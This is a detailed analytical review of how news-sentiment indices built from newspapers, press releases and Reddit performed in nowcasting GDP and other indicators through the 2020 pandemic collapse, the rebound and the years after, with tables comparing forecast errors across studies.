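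The Swiss news index may be weak because it uses headlines and opening lines from three newspapers, and the paper suggests adding French-language and Italian-language newspapers and a dictionary made for economic news. Even so, the Swiss results are a poor basis for claims about text. A revised version of the paper from November 2024 presents the same combined indicator and again concludes that it gives timely and reliable warnings. A reader who knows only that "news and financial data" tracked the pandemic could easily attribute to the news a result that came from bond and share prices.

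The live version also lost a source when the online archive of the *Tages-Anzeiger*, one of the three newspapers, stopped updating on 12 May, two days before the paper came out. Articles from the newspaper's online edition replaced it. The old and new curves had a correlation of 0.99, which is reassuring, though it would be less so for an index that relied on news alone.

### Australia: early, but with small effects

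*News Sentiment and the Economy* (2020), by Nguyen and La Cava of the Reserve Bank of Australia, introduced a news sentiment index with data up to April 2020. The index subtracts the number of negative words from the number of positive words in about 300,000 articles going back to 1987. In early March, its 30-day average pointed to a sharp drop in activity, well before a large business survey came out at the end of the month. The index had also started to rise in February 2009, before that survey showed clear signs of recovery.

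A second index measured the share of articles containing words such as "risk" and "volatility". It reached a record in March 2020, above its level in the 2008–09 crisis, and eased in April. A third index, based on articles about housing, fell towards the end of March. The weekly share of houses sold at auction dropped sharply soon after the restrictions began, so for housing, at least, transaction data confirmed the fall in the news index.

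The fuller study, *Start Spreading the News* (2020), followed in December and reached more cautious conclusions. It estimates what happens to other series after an unexpected rise in news sentiment, meaning one that current and past values of those series don't explain. A rise of one standard deviation is associated with a gain of about half a point in the weekly consumer survey and a monthly change in the unemployment rate that is 0.01 to 0.03 percentage points lower. If these estimates held for large shocks, a fall of three standard deviations would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the unemployment rate in a month. Australia's unemployment rate rose by about two percentage points between March and June 2020.

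The effect on companies' capital spending was larger, at 10–15% of a standard deviation, and lasted almost a year. But changes in the index did not explain GDP growth, and *Start Spreading the News* concludes that the index contains limited information at a quarterly frequency. An index can therefore help identify a turning point in a given month but add little to a GDP nowcast.

### What does an early fall prove?

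The news indices moved early partly because they are daily. A daily series can reflect an event on 12 March by 13 March, while a monthly survey that has finished its interviews cannot reflect it until the next round. Any daily series that responds to bad news, including share prices, will therefore move before such a survey. This difference in timing seems to account for most of the gap in Spain.

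The American evidence is harder to dismiss because newspapers there turned gloomier before households or investors did. Consumer sentiment in the Michigan survey did not fall in February, even though its interviewers were telephoning households throughout the month, after weeks of coverage of the virus. Share prices kept rising until 19 February. The newspaper index therefore contained information that these two measures lacked.

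It is unclear whether a forecaster could have used this warning, because news sentiment also falls when no recession follows. Buckman and colleagues note that their index tends to move with major events, including the Russian financial crisis of August 1998 and the federal government shutdown of October 2013. The American economy kept growing after both. By early February 2020, an economist looking at the index would have seen a fall caused by tension with Iran, which proved temporary, followed by another caused by a disease in China. Nothing in the index showed that the second would matter more. To judge the warning, a researcher would have to count the sharp falls since 1980 and see how many came before a recession, and the letter doesn't do this.

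Later accounts claimed more than the letter showed. It compared two measures of opinion and found that news sentiment fell earlier and further than consumer sentiment. By July, Burri and Kaufmann were citing it as evidence that news sentiment gave reliable and early information on the economy, and the Economics Observatory described it in similar terms. The letter could not have tested that claim, because no American output figures for April or later existed when it came out.

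An early fall in an index is enough for a forecaster deciding whether to look for trouble, but a finance ministry deciding how much to spend on wage subsidies needs to know whether output is 2% or 20% below normal. A fall of three standard deviations is large compared with the index's own history, but it does not correspond to a fixed change in output. On 31 March the index was still above its low points in the previous three recessions, although the economy was shrinking much faster than in any of them.

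### The comparison with 2008

The San Francisco Fed's *Comparing News Sentiment in the Time of COVID-19* compared the pandemic with the financial crisis, counting days from the stock market's peak before each. News sentiment fell at a similar pace and by a similar amount in both, and it ended lower in 2008 only because it had started lower. The recoveries differed. The table adds GDP and the NBER's date for the end of each recession.

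| | Financial crisis | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Stock market peak used as day 0 | 28 August 2008 | 19 February 2020 |
| News sentiment reached its low | About day 50 | About day 50 |
| Stock market reached its low | Day 193 | Day 33 |
| News sentiment afterwards | Recovered almost as fast as it had fallen | Still near its low at the last update |
| Largest quarterly fall in GDP (revised data) | About 2%, October–December 2008 | About 8%, April–June 2020 |
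| End of the recession | June 2009 | April 2020 |

Some of the similarity probably comes from the method. The San Francisco Fed smooths the index, so if the tone of the news dropped overnight and stayed down, the index would take 50 days to complete 92% of its fall. Two very different sudden shocks would therefore both seem to take about 50 days to reach bottom. The starting dates also matter. American share prices reached their overall peak in October 2007 and the recession began that December, so a count from August 2008 leaves out months of bad news. Starting on 19 February 2020 leaves out the fall in January.

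GDP fell much more in the second quarter of 2020 than in any quarter of the financial crisis, although news sentiment dropped by a similar amount. The Bureau of Economic Analysis first estimated that output had fallen at an annual rate of 32.9%, or 9.5% on the previous quarter. It later revised the quarterly fall to about 8%, roughly four times the fall in the worst quarter of that crisis. A forecast based on the 2008 relationship between sentiment and GDP would have put the 2020 fall at about 2%.

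One explanation is that once nearly every economics article is about a crisis, a deeper crisis can lower the average score only a little. Another is that the 2008 crisis reduced output through banks, credit and confidence, while in 2020 governments closed businesses directly. Both explanations imply that a model estimated on past recessions would understate a collapse like the one in 2020.

The index is even harder to match to GDP in the recoveries. In 2008 news sentiment began to rise in October, but output kept falling until the middle of 2009. In 2020 sentiment stayed near its low after early April, although output began to recover in May. The index therefore didn't consistently track either the level of output or its growth, and a forecaster who used it to time the rebound would have been too early in the 2008 crisis and too late in 2020. The San Francisco Fed concludes more narrowly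 that news sentiment and the stock market can move very differently in a crisis.

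## Did news text improve nowcasts of the 2020 collapse and rebound?

Most short-term forecasting models underestimated how far GDP would fall in the spring of 2020. In their 2023 working paper, van Dijk and de Winter attribute this partly to the late arrival of monthly data, a gap that news text might fill. Testing this requires adding text to a benchmark model and comparing the errors with and without it for the second quarter of 2020, when output collapsed, and the third, when much of it recovered.

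The most useful tests cover the euro area and the Netherlands. In the euro area, text improved nowcasts in the first half of the quarter. The Dutch evidence changed between two versions of the same paper, with text helping mainly in crises in the first version and mainly in calm times in the second. The Spanish and Swiss tests end before GDP for the second quarter of 2020 was available, so they can't show whether text improved nowcasts of the collapse and rebound.

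### Why the rebound is a separate problem

Dutch GDP fell by 8.9% in the second quarter of 2020 and grew by 7.9% in the third, compared with average growth of 0.3% a quarter from 2003 to 2019. A news index that correctly signals the fall in the second quarter can easily wrongly signal another in the third, because GDP growth measures change, while the tone of the news often reflects how weak the economy is. In July 2020 the economy was growing fast, but it was still much smaller than in February, and news coverage was still gloomy.

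As an invented example, suppose standardised sentiment was 0 in the first quarter, −3 in the second and −1.5 in the third, and that past data gave the equation growth = 0.3 + sentiment. The second-quarter nowcast is −2.7%, which has the right sign but understates the fall. The third-quarter nowcast is −1.2%, even though the economy is growing at a record rate.

Using the change in sentiment instead of its level would give both nowcasts the right sign. With growth = 0.3 + change in sentiment, they are −2.7% and +1.8%. But a change contains the random errors of two readings, so it is a noisier guide in ordinary quarters.

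An RMSFE for the whole pandemic combines errors from the collapse and the rebound. A model that misses the fall by two points and the rebound by nine has the same RMSFE as one that misses the fall by nine and the rebound by two, but the first would have been far more useful to a finance ministry in May 2020.

### Euro area: gains in the first six weeks

Ashwin and colleagues tested news text for the euro area as a whole. According to Macro Hive, they used about five million articles from 1998 to 2021, taken from newspapers in Germany, France, Italy and Spain. They machine-translated the articles and scored them with six English dictionaries. They also tried translating the dictionaries instead, and the two sets of scores were highly correlated. They weighted the four countries by GDP.

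Each day they made a nowcast from the average sentiment of the quarter so far and the PMI company survey. They compared it with a nowcast from the PMI alone and with the European Central Bank's official projection. All the errors shrank as the quarter went on. The nowcasts with text were more accurate than the other two only in the first half of the quarter, which for the second quarter of 2020 means until about the middle of May. According to *Forecasting GDP in Europe with Textual Data*, Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, publishes its earliest GDP estimate 30 days after the quarter ends. The advantage therefore ended about eleven weeks before the first official figure.

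Text has the most to add early in a quarter. The first PMI of the quarter comes out towards the end of the first month, and until then a model based on the PMI has no data on the current quarter, while a news average has data from the first day. Once the PMI arrives, text adds less because the two series are highly correlated. The central bank's projection is also easier to beat early in a quarter, because the bank publishes projections in the last month of each quarter. In April 2020 the latest one dated from 12 March, before most of the euro area had locked down, so almost any series that reflected the lockdowns would have beaten it.

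### The wrong dictionary and the wrong model

The choice of dictionary made a large difference in 2020. In a box in the article by Hirschbühl and colleagues, Ashwin, Kalamara and Saiz compare a dictionary made for texts about financial stability with Vader, the general-purpose program that the San Francisco researchers also used. The indices built with each moved closely with the PMI from 2000 to 2019. The financial dictionary captured the 2008–09 recession very well but missed the pandemic, while Vader was more consistent across the two episodes.

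Ashwin, Kalamara and Saiz point out that the financial index behaved much like the financial markets, where conditions stayed favourable in 2020 because governments and central banks intervened heavily. If banks are sound and credit is cheap, an article about closed restaurants contains few words from a financial dictionary. A general dictionary includes words such as "death" and "fear", so an index based on it can pick up almost any kind of bad news. This breadth is a weakness when the bad news doesn't affect output, as with a plane crash, but it is useful when nobody knows what the next crisis will be about. The financial dictionary also had an advantage in the earlier test, because its compilers finished it after the 2008 crisis and knew which words were used to describe such a crisis.

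Accuracy also depended on the model. The box compares models by their RMSFE over a moving eight-quarter window, using nowcasts made at the end of each quarter's first month. An ordinary linear regression worked well in calm times. In the financial crisis, ridge regression had the lowest error, particularly with the financial dictionary, and neural networks had the highest. In the pandemic, neural networks did best. The box's results support the claim in Macro Hive's summary that machine-learning models beat ridge regression in turbulent times for the pandemic, but not for the financial crisis.

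Ashwin and colleagues attribute the reversal to the training data. Before 2008 their sample contained no comparable crisis, so a neural network could not learn how GDP responds to extremely bad news. A flexible model can fit many different curves to the same calm quarters, and these curves may give very different predictions when sentiment is far outside the range of those quarters. Ridge regression extends a straight line, so its predictions in a crisis are often wrong but rarely absurd. By 2020 the network could learn from the quarters of 2008–09 that growth falls more steeply when sentiment is very low.

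One past crisis still gives a model little to learn from. The worst quarterly fall in euro area GDP before 2020 was about 3%. A random forest, one of the other methods tested, predicts an average of outcomes in its training data, so in April 2020 it could not have predicted a fall of more than about 3%, however bad the news. A neural network can predict values outside the range of its training data, which may partly explain why it did better, although there is no guarantee that it will get the size of the fall right.

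In January 2020, a forecaster looking back at the only big crisis on record would have chosen the financial dictionary and ridge regression, both of which were the wrong choice for the pandemic. The gain from the best combination in 2020 is therefore larger than a forecaster could have expected at the time.

The eight-quarter window also combines the fall and the rebound. Neural networks had the smallest errors over the pandemic quarters as a group, but this does not show whether text helped with the rebound. Third-quarter nowcasts did have one advantage, since Eurostat was publishing its first second-quarter estimate by the end of July and models could soon learn from the largest fall on record.

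### The Netherlands: gains late in the quarter

Van Dijk and de Winter used a much stronger benchmark, their dynamic factor model with 70 monthly series, and took their news from a single newspaper, *Het Financieele Dagblad*. They kept 582,981 of the 1,093,477 articles it published from January 1985 to mid-January 2021, removing opinion pieces, personal profiles, duplicates and other items with little bearing on the economy.

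A topic model estimated on the whole archive would have let pandemic coverage from 2020 affect its topic estimates for earlier years. To avoid this, the researchers re-estimated the model every month on the latest 15 years of articles, 253 times in all. Each estimation started from the previous month's result, so that topics stayed comparable over time. Between the first 15-year window and the last, "corona" rose from 749th to 8th among the most relevant words in the topic about companies.

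The topics form three layers. The first has four topics: financial markets, firms, economics and politics. Each splits into four narrower topics, and each of those splits into four again, so the second layer has 16 topics and the third has 64. Each article gets a score from a Dutch dictionary of 1,672 words and phrases, based on Loughran and McDonald's, and the score is split among the topics in proportion to their weight in the article. If an article scores −0.02 and is 60% about banks and 40% about housing, banks get −0.012 and housing gets −0.008.

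This design still involves some hindsight. The dictionary counts "corona" and "virus" as negative words and "vaccine" as positive. A forecaster who finished a word list in 2019 would very likely not have included "corona", so the index probably reacts more strongly to the spring of 2020 than that forecaster's index would have.

The test covers 69 quarters, from the third quarter of 2003 to the third quarter of 2020. The best results came from the 16 topics of the second layer. The table shows the relative RMSFE with and without the first quarter of 2009 and the second and third quarters of 2020. The last two columns give the approximate typical error for those three quarters alone, calculated from the rounded published averages.

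| Estimate for a second quarter made on | Benchmark RMSFE | Relative RMSFE with 16 topics | Same, without the three crisis quarters | Typical error in the crisis quarters, no text | Typical error in the crisis quarters, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April (nowcast) | 1.71 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 1 May (nowcast) | 1.47 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 1 June (nowcast) | 1.31 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
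| 1 July (backcast) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| 1 August (backcast) | 0.78 | 0.86 | 1.01 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

With 16 topics, the error was 7% lower on 1 June, 5% lower on 1 July and 14% lower on 1 August. All three gains are statistically significant at the 10% level, a fairly weak standard. The forecasts for the following quarter did not improve.

The gains come almost entirely from the three crisis quarters, as the third column shows, and the 16 topics made practically no difference in the other 66. Van Dijk and de Winter conclude that text is most valuable in a crisis, but their results support this only for the later estimates. On 1 May, a month into the quarter, the typical error in a crisis was 6.5 percentage points with or without text. The largest gain came on 1 August, two weeks before the first official figure.

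This is the opposite of the euro area pattern, in which text helped early. One reason is probably the six-month moving average that van Dijk and de Winter applied to the daily sentiment. On 1 May 2020 about four of the six months in that average came from before the lockdown, but on 1 August only about a month and a half did. Another is probably that the model makes its estimates on the first day of the month, so the 1 April nowcast for the second quarter contains no news from that quarter, even though text is available every day. Van Dijk and de Winter suggest looking more closely at the real-time availability of newspaper data. The benchmarks also differ, and a model with 70 series, including share prices and business surveys, leaves less for text to add than the PMI alone.

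Using four topics improved the estimates less than using 16, and using 64 usually made them worse, by as much as 11% on 1 July. Van Dijk and de Winter suggest that the 64-topic layer is too detailed and noisy.

### The 2024 revision

A year later, van Dijk and de Winter (2024), in *Nowcasting GDP using tone-adjusted time-varying layered news topics*, reported a different result from the same articles and the same 69 quarters. In this revision, 64 topics worked best and the gains came in ordinary times. It reports the mean squared error, which is the square of the RMSFE, so its percentage reductions look larger. A 37% fall in the squared error is a fall of about 21% in the RMSFE. The table converts the figures to make the two versions comparable.

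| Estimate for a second quarter made on | 2023 version, all quarters | 2023 version, without crisis quarters | 2024 version, all quarters | 2024 version, without crisis quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 1 May | 1.05 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 1 June | 1.03 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.80 |
| 1 July | 1.11 | 0.94 | 1.07 | 0.82 |
| 1 August | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.10 | 0.85 |

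*Relative RMSFE of the model with 64 news topics. The 2024 version also leaves out the first quarter of 2020 when it removes the crisis quarters.*

With 64 topics, the two versions' results are more similar than their conclusions. In both, the topics improve nowcasts in ordinary quarters, but the gain disappears or turns into a loss when the sample includes the crises. The gains in ordinary quarters are much larger in the revision, where they are statistically significant. The 2023 conclusion about crises was based on the model with 16 topics.

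Van Dijk and de Winter changed several things at once, so it is hard to say why the results differ. They replaced the six-month average with a monthly one, entered the topics in the model as levels instead of changes, and cut the benchmark from 70 series to 58. The new list contains no consumer or business surveys, which leaves the benchmark without soft data, so some of what the news adds in ordinary quarters may be information that a survey would have supplied. However, the missing surveys can't have weakened the benchmark much in those quarters, because its errors there are about the same in both versions.

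They also replaced any monthly growth rate too far outside a series' usual range with the value at the limit. For example, if the middle half of the monthly changes in a series lies between −1% and 1%, the limit is 7% in either direction, and a fall of 25% enters the model as a fall of 7%. This keeps a few extreme months from distorting the estimates, but it also hides the depth of a collapse. That may explain why the benchmark's RMSFE on 1 August, when most of the official data for the second quarter are in, rose from 0.78 in the 2023 version to 1.27 in the revision. News text didn't improve the nowcasts even though the revised benchmark was much worse in crises.

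The published averages can be used to calculate errors for the first three quarters of 2020 alone. On the middle date for the nowcast (1 May for a second quarter), the typical error was about 6.6 percentage points without text and 6.7 for the model with 58 monthly series and 64 news topics. Assuming that growth would equal its past average also gave an error of about 6.7 points. On the last date for the backcast, the typical error was about 5.5 points without text and 6.2 with it.

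In the revision, the model with news did better than the benchmark in the quarter when GDP dropped by 8.9%, and worse afterwards. The sample includes only one quarter of the rebound, the third of 2020. Since the total error for 2020 was higher with text in the final backcast, the loss in the rebound must have outweighed the gain in the fall. One would expect this from an index entered in levels, as in the invented example above, although the 64 topics also did badly in the 2023 version, which used changes.

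Another possible cause is the number of news series. In the revision, 64 of the 122 monthly series come from one newspaper, so when tone changes in all topics together, it can shift the common factors. In 2008 tone worsened first in the financial markets topic and much later in the others, but in 2020 it worsened in all four broad topics at the same time.

The result was the opposite in the first quarter of 2009, when GDP fell by 3.7%. The model with news did much worse than the benchmark in the mid-quarter backcast. Van Dijk and de Winter say these contradictory results make it hard to conclude whether news topics help in a crisis. They argue that the unusual errors of 2020 should not decide how people judge the model, and emphasise its consistent gains outside crises. This is reasonable for a model that a central bank runs every month, but it doesn't show that news text would help in the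 next sudden collapse.

In the revised model, the 64 topics cut the RMSFE of the nowcasts by 11–13% on data up to the end of 2019, which include the financial crisis. These gains are statistically significant, but, as in the euro area, they did not carry over to the pandemic.

### Five large economies, and Italy

Barbaglia, Consoli and Manzan (2024) extended their American work to France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, using more than 27 million articles (12.5 billion words) from 26 newspapers in five languages. They found that news sentiment helped to predict GDP and other macroeconomic variables, even after controlling for the other indicators a forecaster would have had at the time. The controls make this a strong test, and it covers far more newspapers than the Dutch study.

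This finding strengthens the case that news contains economic information in general, but it doesn't establish that text would have improved the nowcasts for both the fall and the rebound in 2020. A series can be a significant predictor over a long sample and still miss a particular collapse, as the Dutch revision shows, and significance in a regression doesn't guarantee a smaller forecast error.

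Aprigliano and colleagues built indices of sentiment and policy uncertainty from Italian newspapers in a 2021 Bank of Italy paper. Hirschbühl and colleagues say that these indices, like the Spanish ones, helped to monitor activity in real time and nowcast GDP. But this assessment is of their general usefulness and, again, doesn't separate the second quarter of 2020 from the third.

### Text against card payments, searches and job data

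Some other timely data recorded the effects of the lockdowns more directly than the news did. If restaurants make up 2% of GDP and card payments in restaurants fall by 80%, a forecaster can subtract about 1.6% from GDP without estimating any coefficient from past crises. When restaurants reopen and payments recover, the same arithmetic gives their contribution to the rebound. A sentiment score doesn't measure spending, so the forecaster has to learn from earlier recessions what a score of −3 means for GDP, and 2020 was unlike any of them.

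Hirschbühl and colleagues collect results for several of these sources. Most of the tests on payments and searches used pre-pandemic data.

| Fast data | Where | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments and cash withdrawals | Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Spain | Helped to forecast retail sales, consumption and even GDP in the expansion before the pandemic |
| Large-value payments between banks | Italy | Some gains in nowcasts of GDP |
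| Google searches | Euro area | Useful for nowcasting GDP in the first four weeks of a quarter, and less so once official data arrive |
| News sentiment | Euro area | Useful for nowcasting GDP in the first six weeks of a quarter |
| Hiring on LinkedIn | Four largest euro area economies | Gave an early estimate of the rise in unemployment in 2020 |

Google searches and news sentiment both lose most of their value within weeks. Card payments have the further advantage of being financial records, so statisticians rarely revise them. But they cover only some kinds of spending, and a switch from cash to cards can look like growth.

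A direct measure of hiring gave an early signal of the rise in unemployment in 2020. In a box in the same article, Botelho and Consolo used the share of LinkedIn members who started a new job each month. This hiring rate was 6% above its average in the first two months of 2020 and 63% below it in April. They used it to forecast unemployment, starting from the rate in December 2019. The forecast peaked at 8.8% in April 2020, and the official rate peaked at 9.1% in August. Part of the gap in timing arose because governments paid companies to keep workers, so unemployment rose slowly while hiring fell at once.

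The hiring rate also followed the recovery. It rose above its average again in November 2020, fell below it in January 2021 when governments tightened the lockdowns, and was 14% above it in April 2021. It tracked both the collapse and the rebound better than any of the news-based nowcasts, but it measures the labour market, not GDP, and the researchers chose this one series after the crisis had begun.

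Central banks combined high-frequency series into weekly trackers. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Weekly Economic Index uses seven weekly series, and the Bundesbank's index for Germany combines nine with monthly industrial production and quarterly GDP. Pérez-Quirós and Saiz describe a euro area tracker that combines weekly series with established monthly ones. They included a series only if it had at least three years of history, was not too noisy and had a meaningful weight in the combined index. They report that the level of the tracker followed the level of GDP very well through 2020, including the fall and the rebound. They made this comparison afterwards, with monthly data already filled in, so it is weaker evidence than a nowcast made at the time.

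Pérez-Quirós and Saiz also explain that the success of fast data in 2020 may be a poor guide, because the movements that spring were so large that the usual noise hardly mattered. They leave open whether weekly series add anything except noise to the monthly data in normal times. In the Dutch revision, by contrast, news text helped in ordinary quarters and failed in the pandemic.

None of this shows what text would have added to a model that already had card payments or mobility data. The Dutch benchmark contains neither, and the main euro area comparison is with the PMI. *Testing Big Data in a Big Crisis*, a study by economists at the European Commission, did put the sources together, combining traditional indicators with many unconventional ones for the four largest euro area economies. According to *Joint Research Centre*, a GDELT Project notice about the data, the study's news-based series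 come from GDELT, a database that monitors news media around the world.

The Commission's economists estimate thousands of models, from simple regressions to machine learning, and an automatic procedure selects among them and averages their forecasts. Forecasters therefore don't have to decide in advance whether a financial or a general dictionary will suit the next crisis, a choice that would have misled them in January 2020. However, the final nowcast mixes all the sources, so a good result would not show how much the news contributed.

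## Did the gains last after the pandemic?

Text still improved some nowcasts after the pandemic, but the gains were usually small when the benchmark was strong. The most striking gain, from an experiment with ChatGPT, disappeared in 2023 and 2024. News-based indices also gave several false alarms. These years were a new test for many of the best-known indices, which researchers had built before 2021 or tested on the pandemic. In 2022 inflation rose to levels that most forecasters had never worked with, and many of them predicted an American recession that did not come. In the spring of 2025 the United States announced large new tariffs.

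### Newspapers and euro area GDP

Saiz and Medina Magro tested their native-language indices in a daily nowcast of euro area GDP, using the data available at the time. They report in a policy brief that the indices improved on the European Central Bank's benchmark forecasts, especially early in the quarter, before industrial production and retail sales figures come out. Ashwin and colleagues had found the same pattern with translated articles. The native-language indices also forecast GDP better than industrial production, retail sales, the PMI or the European Commission's sentiment indicator did, but that comparison doesn't measure how much the indices add to a forecast that already uses other data.

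They also used the daily indices to estimate the probability that the euro area was in recession. The model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.93 when tested on only two recessions, the sovereign debt crisis and the pandemic. This means it has a 93% chance of giving a randomly chosen recession date a higher probability than a randomly chosen expansion date. Random guessing would score 0.5. The AUC measures only how well the model ranks dates, so it can be high even if the model sometimes gives false alarms, as it did in 2019 and 2022. Both of those signals were short, and weaker than the signals in actual recessions.

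Medina Magro and Saiz found that the separate inflation index predicted the surge in prices during the energy crisis better than professional forecasters or households did. They date the index's downward turn to July 2022 and the turn in actual inflation to March 2023, a lead of eight months. The official inflation rate peaked in October 2022, and measured to that peak, the lead is only three months, which is still useful to a central bank deciding when to stop raising interest rates.

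*Nowcasting and aggregation* measures the gain from adding news more clearly, because it runs the same models with and without news. It uses about 2.5 million articles from *The Economist*, Reuters and the *Wall Street Journal* to build daily series on the economy, employment and inflation for each of 19 euro area countries. The benchmark data are 64 ordinary series, as published at the time. The table shows the RMSFE of a combination of three models, relative to a model that uses only data for the euro area as a whole.

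| Test period | Nowcast made | With news | Without news | Reduction in error from news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2022 | Two months before the quarter's end | 0.693 | 0.701 | 1.1% |
| 2016–2022 | One month before | 0.815 | 0.832 | 2.0% |
| 2016–2022 | At the quarter's end | 0.717 | 0.725 | 1.1% |
| 2016–2019 | Two months before the quarter's end | 0.831 | 0.890 | 6.6% |
| 2016–2019 | One month before | 0.770 | 0.801 | 3.9% |
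| 2016–2019 | At the quarter's end | 0.733 | 0.773 | 5.2% |

News improved the forecasts slightly in all six comparisons. In the calm years, the gain for forecasts made two months before the quarter's end was about 0.01 percentage points of GDP growth, and statistical offices usually publish growth to one decimal place. The percentage gain was smaller when the test included the pandemic and the two years after it, much as in the revised Dutch study.

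The choice of newspapers may have limited the gain. The method uses only sentences that name the country, and three English-language publications probably write little about the economies of Slovenia or Estonia. Local newspapers might do better.

### ChatGPT and the purchasing managers' reports

Sun and de Bondt tried a much smaller body of text. Every month S&P Global, the company that runs the PMI survey, publishes a press release with about two pages of commentary on what some 5,000 euro area companies reported. It describes output, orders, jobs and prices, and quotes some of the managers' explanations. Sun and de Bondt gave ChatGPT each release since January 2008 and asked it to act as an economic expert and rate activity from −4 (contracting significantly) to +4 (expanding significantly). They averaged the three monthly scores in each quarter.

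The study uses commentary on a survey, so it can't show whether newspapers help with forecasting. It does test whether text contains information that the published numbers leave out.

The two benchmarks were hard to beat. One was the growth forecast in the central bank's staff projections. The other was Eurostat's first estimate of GDP, which is already an official figure. The target was GDP as it stood when Sun and de Bondt wrote the paper, after revisions. Their equation was:

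GDP growth = b × text score + benchmark nowcast + error

The benchmark forecast has a fixed weight of one, so the text score can only correct it. For the staff projections, estimates of b, the weight on the text score, ranged from 0.05 to 0.15. With b at 0.08, a score of −1 lowers a growth forecast from 0.30% to 0.22%.

The text scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the PMI, but adding the PMI to the equation didn't help. Sun and de Bondt suggest that the commentary contains judgement and anecdotes that the index lacks, and that it covers services, for which official data arrive late. When they changed the prompt to define activity more broadly, including orders and deliveries, the correlation with the PMI fell to 0.69 and the estimated effects were generally a little smaller.

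The forecasts for each year from 2016 onwards used a value of b estimated on data up to the end of the previous year. The average gain given in the abstract is about 20%, excluding the two most recent years. The detailed results for the same years show smaller average reductions in error, of 8–9% against the staff projections and 17–18% against Eurostat's first estimate. The gain was large in 2017, but in 2023 and 2024 the nowcasts with text were worse than the benchmarks.

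Sun and de Bondt explain that the benchmarks were exceptionally accurate in those two years, and that the errors of Eurostat's first estimate were close to zero. When an estimate has no error, any correction makes it worse. If the first estimate is 0.02 points too low and the text lowers it by another 0.04, the error triples to 0.06 points, which is still small. The nowcasts with text were accurate in absolute terms in both years.

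But the benchmark may be less accurate than it appears. De Bondt and Sun note in their policy brief that statisticians can take up to three years to finalize GDP figures. At the time of the test, the 2017 figures had been revised for years but those for early 2024 had barely been revised, so the first estimate for 2024 was bound to be close to the figure treated as actual. If later revisions are large, some of the lost gain could return. Repeating the test with the GDP figures available now would show whether it does.

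The text may also have become too gloomy. In Sun and de Bondt's chart, the text score falls further than the PMI at the end of the sample. Since b is positive, a low score lowers the nowcast, which adds error when the benchmark is already right. Or ChatGPT's training data may have included later accounts of the earlier years, which would inflate the gains in those years more than in the latest ones.

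The gains also come late in the quarter. When Sun and de Bondt fitted the equation with scores from only the first month or two, the effect was mostly not statistically significant. It became reliable only with all three months, and stronger evidence came from the release published about a week before Eurostat's first estimate. Newspaper text is most useful in the early weeks, so the two kinds of text might complement each other, but none of these studies combined them.

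### Reddit against newspapers

*Nowcasting the euro area with social media data* (Boss, Longo and Onorante, 2025) compared newspapers with Reddit for forecasting inflation and unemployment, rather than GDP. It used posts from 2012 to 2023 in Reddit's largest forum on European affairs, 4,825 that mentioned inflation and 1,934 that mentioned unemployment. Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, labelled each post and its comments as a sign of a rise in inflation or unemployment, a fall, or neither.

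Comments count as votes on a post's label, so if a post signals higher unemployment but most commenters disagree, its label can change to neutral or even to the opposite. This happened to 11% of inflation posts and 15% of unemployment posts. Boss and colleagues added up the labels for each day, smoothed the totals and used a MIDAS regression to nowcast the monthly figures from January 2018 to December 2023. The benchmark used only the previous month's value. The newspaper series were the European ones by Barbaglia, Consoli and Manzan, and the market series were inflation swaps, contracts whose price reflects the inflation that investors expect.

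| Target | Best Reddit series | Best newspaper series | Best inflation swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Food prices | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Energy prices | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.03 |
| Unemployment rate, under 25s | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.04 |

*RMSFE relative to the benchmark. Lower is better.*

Reddit did better than newspapers on every target, but the comparison favored Reddit. Boss and colleagues built 120 Reddit series for each subject, varying the rules for smoothing and counting comments, and report the one with the lowest error in the test itself. They had only three newspaper series to choose from. Even if all the series were equally informative, the best of 120 would usually look better than the best of three, and a forecaster in 2018 could not have known which series would do best.

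The scoring methods also differed. A language model scored the Reddit posts, while a dictionary and grammatical rules scored the newspapers. Against human labels, the language model's accuracy was 0.71 for inflation posts and 0.75 for unemployment posts, where 1 is perfect, while two economic dictionaries scored between 0.29 and 0.34. Reddit users write in slang, so dictionaries probably do worse there than on newspapers. Comparing the two sources therefore can't separate the value of Reddit from the value of the language model. Running the same model on the newspaper articles would help separate them.

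The Reddit sample is also small for a daily index, with about one inflation post a day and one unemployment post every two days. The best series for food prices averages the posts over a whole year, which suggests that it tracks the slow rise and fall of inflation more than daily news.

Most of the gains came in unusual times. For unemployment, forecasts using Reddit or newspapers clearly beat the benchmark only once, after the COVID-19 recession, when the benchmark made large errors. For inflation, swaps did better than Reddit at the start of the pandemic and in the first part of the price surge, and Reddit improved as inflation began to fall. These results fit a common finding that timely data help most in turmoil, though a benchmark that uses only last month's figure is also easiest to beat then.

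Boss, Longo and Onorante (2026) add in *Nowcasting the euro area with social interaction* that the Reddit series move with surveys of business and consumer expectations, even after controlling for other economic data. The posts still end in 2023, so the new version doesn't extend the test to later years.

### False alarms in 2022 and 2025

The American indices were even harder to interpret. Harris and Sojourner (2024) followed the San Francisco Fed's index up to September 2023 in *Why are Americans so displeased with the economy?*, an essay for the research institute Brookings. The index's recent values were similar to those in the recession of the early 2000s and in the slow recovery after the 2008–09 crisis, even though unemployment had been below 4% for about two years and the economy was growing.

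Gloomy news coverage in mid-2022 had some basis in official data. The Bureau of Economic Analysis first estimated that GDP had fallen at an annual rate of 1.4% in the first quarter and 0.9% in the second. It later revised the second-quarter figure to a small rise, and the NBER has not dated a recession in that year. Like the newspapers, most professional forecasters wrongly expected a recession that summer, according to Brookings' *The paradox between the macroeconomy and household sentiment* (2024). Journalists quote forecasters, so a news index partly reflects forecasters' errors.

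By 2023 the official data no longer supported the pessimism in the news, and GDP grew by 3.0% over the four quarters to mid-2024. A forecaster who treated news sentiment as a measure of output would have been too pessimistic for well over a year.

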